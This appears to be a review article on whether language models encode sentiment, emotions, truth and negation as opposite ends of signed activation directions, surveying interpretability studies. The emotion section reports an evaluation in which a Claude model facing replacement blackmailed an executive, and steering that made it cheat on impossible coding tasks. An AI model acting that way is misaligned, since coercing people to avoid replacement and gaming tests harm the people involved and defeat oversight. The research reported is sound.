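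A third kind of measurement changes one word in a sentence and looks at the effect on a later word. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, did this for 1,200 words in several models. These are the average angles for Llama 3, where a larger angle means a larger change:

| Change to the sentence | Later word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | 15.3° | 12.4° |
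| Replace a word with an antonym | 22.9° | 17.0° |
| Add a negation | 30.4° | 21.8° |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 39.2° | 27.2° |

Replacing a word with its antonym changes the activation more than replacing it with a synonym, but much less than a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. An angle of 22.9° has a cosine of 0.92. These vectors evidently encode much about wording and topic, and opposite meanings account for a fairly small part of the difference between them.

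The measurements rule out the simplest version of the antipodal hypothesis, in which the whole vector for "cold" is the reverse of the vector for "hot". They don't rule out a bipolar axis, because a large shared part can hide a signed difference, and these comparisons apparently also left in the common offset of raw activations.

### A signed quantity for predicting the next word

The second explanation starts from the training task. In the earlier formula for next-word probabilities, the log-odds between two candidate words depend on a single dot product. Suppose praise in a film review makes "wonderful" more likely than "awful", "recommend" more likely than "avoid" and "five stars" more likely than "one star", while criticism does the reverse. One signed number can then control all of these odds, so storing praise and criticism separately would gain nothing.

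Bayes' rule gives a reason for the number to have a meaningful zero. Suppose the reviewer's verdict is either positive or negative, and that the sentences are independent of one another once the verdict is known. Then

log [P(positive | text) / P(negative | text)] = prior log-odds + Σ log [P(sentence | positive) / P(sentence | negative)].

Each sentence of praise raises the total, and each criticism lowers it. A sentence about the film's running time is about equally likely in a positive or negative review, so it barely changes the total. A model could keep this total along one direction of the residual stream, where addition is the basic operation. Neutral text would then lie between the poles, as the geometric claim requires.

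A single number is no longer enough when the model must also predict neutral continuations. Suppose the next word is "wonderful", "awful" or "long", with scores of s + t, s − t and 0, where t is the signed sentiment and s is how opinionated the text is. Suppose also that each word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

| Text so far | t | s | "wonderful" | "awful" | "long" |
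|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Praise | 1 | 0 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Criticism | −1 | 0 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Strongly mixed | 0 | 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |

No value of t alone can produce the last row, so training on next-word prediction also favors a direction for s. Real praise and criticism probably both have a positive s, and a shared component like this raises the cosine between the two poles. This explanation therefore predicts a signed difference between the poles, but an exact cosine of −1 only where a shared component doesn't help predict the text.

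The closest experimental evidence comes from a small network that Prieto and colleagues trained to output the compass direction of one US city from another, such as north-west. A linear probe explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of held-out cities. Correlations between inputs could not explain this result, because no pair of cities appeared more than once. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the embedding reduced accuracy on the task from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. East and west became two ends of one axis because subtracting coordinates solves the task. This shows that training can create a signed axis solely because it is useful, though the network was tiny and did not predict words.

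### Mercy and cruelty in one story

The explanations make different predictions for value concepts that often appear in the same text. Mercy and cruelty are a good test because a story about one often contains the other, as when a king condemns a prisoner and the queen asks for a pardon.

| | Saving space | Signed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts end up opposite | Those that are rarely active together, related or not | Those that shift the odds between the same continuations |
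| Mercy and cruelty | Perpendicular or overlapping, since they often co-occur | Opposite signs wherever "pardon" competes with "execute" |
| A model with more dimensions | Opposite pairs become perpendicular | The axis remains |

If training puts two concepts at opposite ends of one axis to save space, mercy and cruelty would be a poor pair, because they would cancel out in stories where both matter. Opposites that are rarely mentioned would be better candidates, as would unrelated concepts that never appear together.

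Stories that contain both opposites are less of a problem for the signed-quantity account because a transformer computes a separate activation for each token. The projection could be negative at a word about the king and positive at a word about the queen. The average over the whole story would then be close to zero on this axis, and might retain little more than what the two concepts share, such as one person's power over another. A single character who is both merciful and cruel is harder to represent and, like the mixed review above, would need a second direction.

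The signed quantity seems the more plausible explanation for value concepts, because they occur together too often for the space-saving argument to work well and often influence the same choices in a text. But the case rests on reasoning and on small networks, and none of the studies above tested it directly. A direct test would take many pairs of opposites and measure how often the two concepts in each pair occur together and how strongly they compete for the same continuations. It would then check which of these measures better predicts the cosine between the two concepts' directions, measured from a matched neutral baseline.

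## Sentiment and emotion

Of the value concepts, sentiment is probably the best candidate for a signed axis. Good and bad are opposites with a neutral middle, where much text falls, and praise and criticism shift the odds of the same next words in opposite directions. Most work on sentiment in transformers builds on a 2023 study in which Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of open models.

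### The 2023 sentiment direction

The study's main examples were toy film reviews built from a template. Each reviewer either calls the film something like "incredible" and says they enjoyed it, or calls it something like "horrible" and says they hated it. The researchers recorded the activation at the adjective and used five methods to compute a direction from it. One of these, *distributed alignment search*, trains the direction so that swapping a positive and a negative review's projections onto it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

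Researchers tested the sentiment axis on ordinary text by projecting words from web pages onto it. They divided the range of projections into 20 equal bins and had GPT-4 label a sample of words from each. Words at one end were mostly negative, words at the other end were mostly positive, and those in a wide middle range were mostly neutral. Among the most extreme 0.1% of words at each end, positions on the axis matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89%, depending on the method.

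The wide neutral stretch is a little surprising, because if the projection measured only strength of sentiment, mildly positive and mildly negative words should fill much of the space between the ends. Tigges and colleagues take the neutral stretch as a sign of superposition, in which interference from unrelated features pushes neutral words slightly towards one end or the other. Interference can shift the projection as much as sentiment does. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this typically takes an unrelated component about 28 times as long as the sentiment component.

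If sentiment is a signed axis, neutral words should have projections between those of positive and negative words. But a projection discards everything perpendicular to the axis, so this test cannot show whether neutral words lie on the line between the poles or far from it.

The causal test was *directional patching*. The researchers ran a model on a positive and a negative review, and at one layer replaced the projection in one run with the value from the other, leaving everything perpendicular to the direction alone. They then measured how far the log-odds between a positive and a negative answer moved towards those of the other review. At 100%, changing this one number has the same effect as changing the whole review. These are the results for Pythia-1.4b at the best layer for each method:

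| Direction | Toy reviews: shift | Toy reviews: verdict flipped | Real reviews: shift | Real reviews: verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 110% | 100% | 47% | 54% |
| Linear probe | 71% | 86% | 31% | 17% |
| Difference of means | 74% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The real reviews were 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human labels. A shift of 50% would leave a review halfway between the two originals. Every direction except the random one went well past this point on the toy reviews, which is evidence that the sentiment was reversed and not just removed. None reached it on average on the real reviews, so a single number accounts for a substantial part of the model's prediction there, but less than half. Two- and three-dimensional versions of distributed alignment search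 did slightly worse than the single direction, possibly because they overfitted the toy examples.

These tests allow only two answers, but free text can also fit neither, and the evidence from it is more anecdotal. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 continue an enthusiastic film review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to its activations. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

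They also found that the models summarize the sentiment of a clause at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Above-chance accuracy on the Treebank fell by 76% when the sentiment component was removed everywhere, and by 36% when it was removed only at commas. So a researcher who wants a neutral baseline needs neutral texts, not just neutral words, because the activations at neutral words in an emotional text may carry the emotion of the words before them.

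Negation can test whether the sign of a projection onto the sentiment axis follows the meaning of a phrase. For 27 examples with phrases such as "never fail" and "don't doubt", the researchers compared the projection at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2. The projections for "fail" and "doubt" went from negative to positive. The sign changed in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method, but the median size of the change ranged from 44% to 107%, so the reversal was apparently only partial for some directions. The examples favour a signed axis because negating "fail" implies success, whereas a film that is "not wonderful" may be average rather than bad.

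### Where neutral text lies

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) later examined the position of neutral text directly. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into one vector so that similar sentences get similar vectors. Their three corpora contained about 19,000 sentences that people had rated for sentiment, including Facebook posts, Hemingway's prose and Danish hymns. They called a sentence positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the corpus average, negative if at least one below, and neutral otherwise.

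The positive-minus-negative direction worked well as a readout. Its projections had a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.70 with the human ratings. The corpus used to find the direction made little difference. On Facebook posts, a direction from the literary corpus reached 0.66, compared with 0.68 for a direction from the posts themselves.

The average of the neutral sentences, however, lay to one side of the axis, so the three class averages formed a triangle. A plot of the literary sentences showed a curved cloud. Lyngbaek and colleagues conclude that a straight line is only an approximation and that neutrality is more than the absence of sentiment.

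They also report that the negative-to-positive vector had higher cosines with the negative-to-neutral and neutral-to-positive vectors than those two had with each other. This is true of any triangle, because the first vector is the sum of the other two and so points between them. Whether the poles lie in opposite directions from neutral depends on how far the neutral average is from the line between them. If it is directly to one side of the midpoint and half as far from it as each pole is, the cosine between the directions from neutral to the two poles is −0.6. If it is equally far, the cosine is 0. Lyngbaek and colleagues describe all three cosines as strong, which suggests that the poles lie in largely opposite directions from neutral.

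This result calls for caution because the experiment used only one embedding model, which has 278 million parameters and does not generate text. The neutral sentences also did not match the others in topic or phrasing, so part of the sideways displacement could come from their topic.

Another possible source is emotional intensity, which psychologists call *arousal*. Rapturous and furious sentences are both intense, and neutral ones usually are not, so plotting intensity against *valence* (how positive or negative a feeling is) would give a U-shaped curve. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) reports that Choi and Weber found roughly this shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Hollowell found only a weak version in a larger Gemma model, with a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of valence and the arousal component.

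### Differences by layer and by tone

The two poles may also emerge at different stages of processing. The 2026 workshop paper *Negative Before Positive* used activation patching on several open models to find which layers matter for good and bad news. Negative outcomes depended mostly on early layers, while the effect of positive outcomes peaked in middle to late ones. Changing good news to bad news on the same topic produced responses of opposite sign, so the layers were responding to more than the topic.

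If a model computed valence as one number in one step, positive and negative valence should matter at the same depth. The finding is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the signed axis. It is still compatible with early layers writing the negative part onto an axis and later layers adding the positive part. A researcher who reads only an early layer could then find a "negative" direction whose opposite end represents little.

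Tone makes a difference too. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote each pair in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children. For each pair, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model.

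The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction across tone and audience families. For events not used to find the shared direction, a family's average difference had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with it. Individual pairs aligned much less closely, since the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference, or a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55.

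These figures are consistent because averaging removes what is specific to each pair. Suppose the shared part makes up 20% of the squared length and the remainders are unrelated to one another. A single pair then has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, but the average of 33 pairs has a cosine of 0.94. The sentiment direction can therefore be very stable even when individual texts vary a lot.

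Some of that variation is systematic. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone or audience from the remainder more often than with shuffled labels. When they steered Llama with the tone-related part, judges in blind comparisons preferred the steered text as a match for the intended tone 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. The difference between a positive and a negative text therefore depends partly on tone, so changing the sign of a vector built only from formal reviews may reverse more than sentiment. The study had no neutral accounts, so it supports the readout claim but does not test the geometric one.

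### Emotion vectors

People distinguish many feelings that have the same valence, such as fear, anger and grief. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They computed a vector for each emotion in four steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion word or its synonyms.
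2. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
3. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most.

The largest component of variation among the vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for about 26% of the variance and, across the 45 emotions with ratings, had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second component accounted for about 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. Emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosines. Sofroniew and colleagues show these cosines as a colour map without giving values, so the result does not establish how close they are to −1.

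The third step affects what that sign means. Centring 171 vectors forces an average cosine of only about −0.006, so it does not by itself make joy and sadness strongly opposed. But it moves the origin to the average *emotional* story. Joy and sadness could even have a positive cosine if measured from neutral stories instead. The fourth step doesn't supply a neutral baseline, because it removes the directions in which neutral dialogues differ from one another without subtracting their average.

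The average of the 171 emotions is probably unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted them into ten clusters, and 98 fell into those named for hostile anger, fear and overwhelm, or despair and shame. The joyful, peaceful, grateful and amused clusters contained 46 in total. The "happy" vector is happiness minus this average, so subtracting the vector also adds a little of the average emotion. This may make the result sadder than removing happiness alone would.

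Hollowell repeated the procedure on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, using the base version, which has not been trained as an assistant. Claude wrote a new set of 205,200 stories, and Hollowell recorded Gemma's activations while it processed them. The largest component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. With only 45 rated emotions, this is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 0.81. The valence axis therefore does not depend on one company's model or on training as an assistant.

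Arousal was less robust. Its correlation of 0.67 was almost the same as Claude's, but it appeared as a separate second component only in later layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Other open-model studies that Hollowell reviews show a similar contrast between valence and arousal. In three models, Sun and colleagues found single components that correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but none that correlated with arousal above 0.54. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the strength of the arousal axis depended on which set of stories they used.

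Much of the valence axis may come from vocabulary. Hollowell also computed emotion vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that each token has before any layer processes it. The largest component of these emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings but only 0.18 with arousal ratings. Stories about happy people contain happier words, even without the word "happy". The layers then strengthen a valence axis that is already present in the embeddings.

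Hollowell found that in natural text, emotions with similar vectors tended to have high projections on the same tokens. The cosines between the vectors predicted this pattern with a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because some agreement between cosines and projections is guaranteed. Two exactly opposite vectors, for example, give opposite projections for any activation.

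### Valence and the three claims

Valence clearly passes the readout test. Directions derived from toy reviews, literature and model-written stories all rank new text by how positive it is, in models of very different sizes.

The evidence for the geometric claim is weaker. In the only direct measurement from neutral text, the poles pointed in largely, but not exactly, opposite directions. Models also have more than one valence axis. Sofroniew and colleagues computed separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, though the emotions were arranged similarly within each set. This allows a model to represent a cheerful reply to a miserable user without the two emotions cancelling.

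Steering with vectors for opposite emotions shifts Claude's preferences in opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion vector to Claude's activations on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated strongly with how well the emotion's projection had predicted Claude's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). How well it predicted them depended largely on the emotion's valence.

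The emotion vectors moved ratings to both sides of the unsteered rating, which serves as a midpoint. But the comparison is between adding two different vectors. It shows that bliss and hostility have opposite effects on the ratings, but it doesn't show that subtracting bliss produces hostility. The steering, at half the typical length of an activation, was also strong enough that Claude's descriptions of the activities began to lose their content.

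Valence passes the causal test when the vector is built from both poles. The best evidence is the GPT-2 experiment, in which subtracting a positive-minus-negative vector turned an enthusiastic review negative. None of these studies reports the stricter test of subtracting a positive-minus-neutral vector from neutral text, so whether the two poles are opposites when measured independently remains open. *Negative Before Positive* gives a reason to expect some asymmetry, since it found that good and bad news matter at different depths in the model.

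### What lies opposite fear or anger

The vector for a single emotion passes a readout test in one direction, since it detects when the emotion is present. The "terrified" vector had a higher projection when a cheerful user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the user mentioned 1,000 mg. When a user said they were *not* feeling an emotion, the projection in late layers fell to near zero, while it stayed strongly positive for users who did feel it. In the GPT-2 examples, by contrast, negation changed the sign of the sentiment projection. "Not afraid" is apparently represented as the absence of fear, as one would expect of a unipolar concept. Zero on these vectors need not be exactly neutral, though, since Hollowell found that in Gemma the projections onto different emotion vectors each had a large offset.

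Steering is a more direct test. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model continue conversations in which a friend asks a distressed man called David whether they can help, and subtracted the vector for his emotion:

| Emotion subtracted | David's situation | Reply without steering | Reply after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | His grandmother has died | Feels lost without her | Glad to see his friend and "really excited" |
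| Anger | His wife has been unfaithful | So angry he could kill her | "Very happy", but unsure what to do |
| Fear | A creditor has threatened to kill him | Afraid of being killed | Explains the threat and calls it "a bit of a bind" |
| Desperation | His marriage is failing | Confused and at a loss | Thanks his friend and feels "a bit overwhelmed" |

These are single examples, so they only suggest a pattern. Subtracting sadness moved the reply past neutral to happiness, its usual opposite. Subtracting anger also produced happiness, though happiness is more the opposite of sadness than of anger. Subtracting fear or desperation mostly just made the reply less distressed. None of the replies expressed courage, forgiveness or any other opposite specific to the emotion subtracted.

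The words that each vector affects also suggest that fear has no definite opposite. A vector's direct effect on the scores of possible next words is linear, so subtracting it raises exactly the words that adding it lowers. In Claude, the words that the "afraid" vector lowered most included "enthusiasm" and "enjoyed", and those for "angry" included "exciting" and "adventure". Both sets suggest general good spirits. In Gemma, Hollowell found that "afraid" lowered "exasperated", "frustrated" and "baffled", while "angry" lowered "smiles" along with fragments that had no clear theme. If fear had a definite opposite, the two models should agree better on which words "afraid" lowers.

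A map with two dimensions, valence and arousal, explains much of this. On this map, fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so they share an opposite that is pleasant and mild, roughly contentment. Sadness is unpleasant and subdued, so its opposite is pleasant and lively, which fits David's excitement. But the two dimensions account for only about 41% of the variance among Claude's emotion vectors. The rest includes whatever distinguishes fear from anger, and reversing that part may not give a recognisable emotion.

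Calm and desperation come closest to being a pair of opposites. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered it with each vector at a twentieth of the typical activation length:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
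|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Subtracting calm had nearly the same effect as adding desperation. The rates of zero are less informative, because a rate cannot fall any lower, so an assistant that is merely not desperate would have the same rate as a serene one. In a related test with impossible programming tasks, subtracting calm and adding desperation both made Claude more likely to cheat. But they were evidently not the same change, because subtracting calm produced outbursts in capital letters, while adding desperation left no visible sign of emotion in the example transcript.

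Other pairs fit a single axis less well. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the assistant became confident and showed few moral reservations. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, adding "loving" made Claude encourage the belief, and subtracting "loving" made Claude blunter and less warm than usual, but not hateful.

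Hiding an emotion is different from reversing it. Sofroniew and colleagues computed "deflection" vectors from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another. These vectors had very low cosine similarity with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. Adding the fear deflection vector made David insist that he was not afraid of anything, whereas subtracting the ordinary fear vector had made him explain his problem. A model that says it isn't angry could therefore have a low projection on the ordinary anger vector, a high projection on the anger deflection vector, or both.

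Fear and anger are thus better described as unipolar concepts that each include some negative valence. Subtracting either one first removes the emotion. Any opposite feeling that then appears seems to come mainly from the valence and arousal that fear and anger share with other emotions.

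## Truth, falsehood and lying

A plain factual statement is either true or false, with no neutral middle like the one feelings have. If a model represents this with one signed number, the same direction should separate true statements from false ones whatever their topic or grammar. The word "not" is a good test because it reverses a sentence's truth while changing almost none of its other words.

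### A single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used statements that the models could very probably identify as true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find the direction, they recorded the activation at the full stop and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two larger models, a direction found on one topic often separated true from false statements on another. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

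They also ran a causal test. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. The researchers added the truth vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the vector so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe reading as the average true one. In the results below, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model gave the statement the opposite label as confidently as it did for real statements of that kind.

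| Source of the vector | 13B model: false to true | 13B model: true to false | 70B model: false to true | 70B model: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, but the model could choose between only two answers, which is a common weakness of such tests. The last row is a control whose vector comes from text that states no facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. It still produced more than half of the full effect in the smaller model, probably because true statements about Spanish words are also the likely ones. Across these statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. Some of the apparent effect of truth may therefore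 be an effect of plausibility.

However, truth as read out by a probe is clearly different from plausibility. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where truth and plausibility conflict. Negation often creates this conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false.

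Levinstein and Herrmann had found that a truth probe trained on affirmative statements failed on statements with "not". Marks and Tegmark found that this problem depends on the layer. In early layers of the 13B model, the truth direction (from false to true) for negated city statements was roughly opposite to the truth direction for affirmative ones. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Scale had a similar effect. The truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model and aligned in the 70B model.

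They suggest this happens because the models also represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so close association coincides with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

### Four kinds of sentence

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model with two directions. It starts from four kinds of sentence, which are true or false and affirmative or negated. Each grammatical form has its own truth direction:

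t_A = average(true affirmative) − average(false affirmative)

t_N = average(true negated) − average(false negated)

The *general truth direction* t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the *polarity-sensitive direction* t_P is proportional to t_A − t_N. Bürger and colleagues approximate each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

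| Sentence | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Product (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | − | + |

The name "polarity-sensitive" is a little misleading, because adding "not" to a sentence changes the sign of its t_G component but not of its t_P component. The last column is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan, so t_P indicates whether the sentence would be true without "not". This corresponds to the close association that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

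The equation also shows when a probe trained on affirmative sentences will fail. It implies that t_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and t_N = 2(t_G − t_P), so

t_A · t_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the affirmative direction also ranks true negated sentences above false ones. If t_G and t_P are the same length, it cannot separate the true negated sentences from the false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones higher.

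In layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, t_G classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, even on topics left out of training. t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B had the same structure. Adding sentences with "and" or "or" revealed no important third direction. True and false numerical comparisons separated only along t_G, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated.

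None of this tests whether true and false are bipolar in the geometric sense. When a dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, μ is the midpoint of their averages rather than a neutral baseline.

### How much of an affirmative truth axis is truth

In July 2026, Vicidomini measured these directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one.

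| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | Affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| t_A | Negated statements | 0.079 |
| t_G | Negated statements | 0.954 |

The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. Suppose both have length 1. As with any two vectors of equal length, t_A is then the sum of a shared part, (t_A + t_N)/2, and a perpendicular part, (t_A − t_N)/2. The shared part lies along t_G and the other along t_P. Their squared lengths are

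(1 − 0.415)/2 = 0.29 and (1 + 0.415)/2 = 0.71.

So only 29% of the squared length of t_A is general truth, and 71% is polarity-sensitive. The cosine of t_A with t_G is √0.29, about 0.54, and its cosine with t_P is about 0.84. The polarity-sensitive part changes sign for negated sentences, so the gap between true and false along t_A is 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42 times the gap for affirmative ones. This is why t_A, which separates true from false affirmative sentences almost perfectly, has an AUC close to 0 rather than 0.5 on negated ones.

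The assumption that t_A and t_N are equally long matters. If t_N were half as long as t_A, the cosine between t_A and t_G would be 0.87, and t_G would hardly separate negated statements. Since t_G scored 0.954 on them, the lengths are probably fairly similar.

### From association to truth

Two directions are not quite enough to describe all four kinds of sentence. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) wrote true and false versions of each city statement, with and without "not". They then looked for the directions in Llama-2-7B along which the versions of a statement differ most, relative to the overall variation. The top three directions separated the sentences by whether they were true, whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and whether they contained "not".

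The three directions are orthogonal because the method always returns perpendicular directions, and there are no more than three because four averages cannot span more than three dimensions. Neither fact is evidence about the model. It is informative, however, that each direction matches one simple distinction. This agrees with the two-direction account, which first removes grammatical polarity by subtracting separate averages for affirmative and negated statements.

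The same method can show when a truth dataset contains another contrast. In one dataset, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem found that the leading direction for this dataset separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as hungry dinner guests from gracious ones. Only the next direction predicted the correct answer, with 70% accuracy, so a researcher who assumed that the leading direction represented truth would have been measuring something closer to sentiment.

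The relative strength of t_G and t_P changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G only about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers t_G was the stronger direction and t_P had weakened. Treating these shares as squared lengths gives a cosine between t_A and t_N of (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

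Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers they worked on both kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition within the model rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

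This order has a plausible explanation. In the table of four sentences, the truth of a sentence is the product of the other two columns. "Paris is not in Japan" is true because the pairing and the "not" are both minus, and two minuses multiply to a plus. Adding two vectors can't produce this product, so the model needs a nonlinear step to compute it. Early layers could hold the pairing and the "not" as separate components, and later layers could combine them into a single sign for truth.

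Truth probes may transfer better from affirmative to negated statements in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. The researchers also used only one layer per model, between about a third and two fifths of the way through. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, in the middle of the transition. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how early each one completes the transition, rather than whether it does.

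Even in later layers, one truth direction does not work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On lists of five cities, its AUC fell to 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In early and middle layers, adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one without the question.

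A single axis also works less well on varied data. In Vicidomini's experiments, it scored 0.792 on one varied set of facts, compared with 0.854 for a full linear probe. When the data also included questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the axis's score fell to 0.638, while the probe still reached 0.841. The information was still linearly readable, but one direction no longer captured most of it.

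### "Not" as a direction of its own

If models represent negation separately from truth, researchers should be able to add or remove "not" without changing the rest of a sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), using six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they subtracted the average activation of the affirmative sentences from that of the negated ones to get a vector. The models then translated new sentences while the researchers added or subtracted 2, 4 or 6 times this vector at one layer.

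A trial counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost a negation, stayed in the right language, was not garbled and otherwise kept its content. Adding the vector to affirmative sentences succeeded in 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from negated sentences succeeded in 74.5% to 100%. Random directions typically scored 0%.

The languages mark negation very differently (French, for instance, puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb), but their vectors were largely interchangeable. A vector from English sentences added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99% across the four languages. In the three models with available sparse autoencoders, one direction from the autoencoder's learned dictionary was also enough to control negation.

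The effect also occurs when a sentence expresses negation without the word "not". The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling" instead of an explicit negation. Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning of 68% of these translations, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

This is good causal evidence for a negation direction, but negation looks like a unipolar concept. A sentence without "not" is an ordinary sentence, so subtracting the vector from a negated sentence returns it to the baseline. Testing whether the opposite direction represents anything would require subtracting the vector from sentences that are already affirmative. This might add emphasis ("We *will* finish the chapter") or have no particular effect.

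The negation vector also can't simply be part of the truth axis. Adding a fixed vector moves every sentence the same distance along t_G, whereas adding "not" should make true sentences false and false ones true. Any effect of the vector on truth must come from what later layers do with it. Nguyen and colleagues measured the wording of translations, not the truth projection, so a natural next experiment would be to add the vector in an early layer and check whether the sign of the projection onto t_G reverses in a later one.

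### True, false and neither

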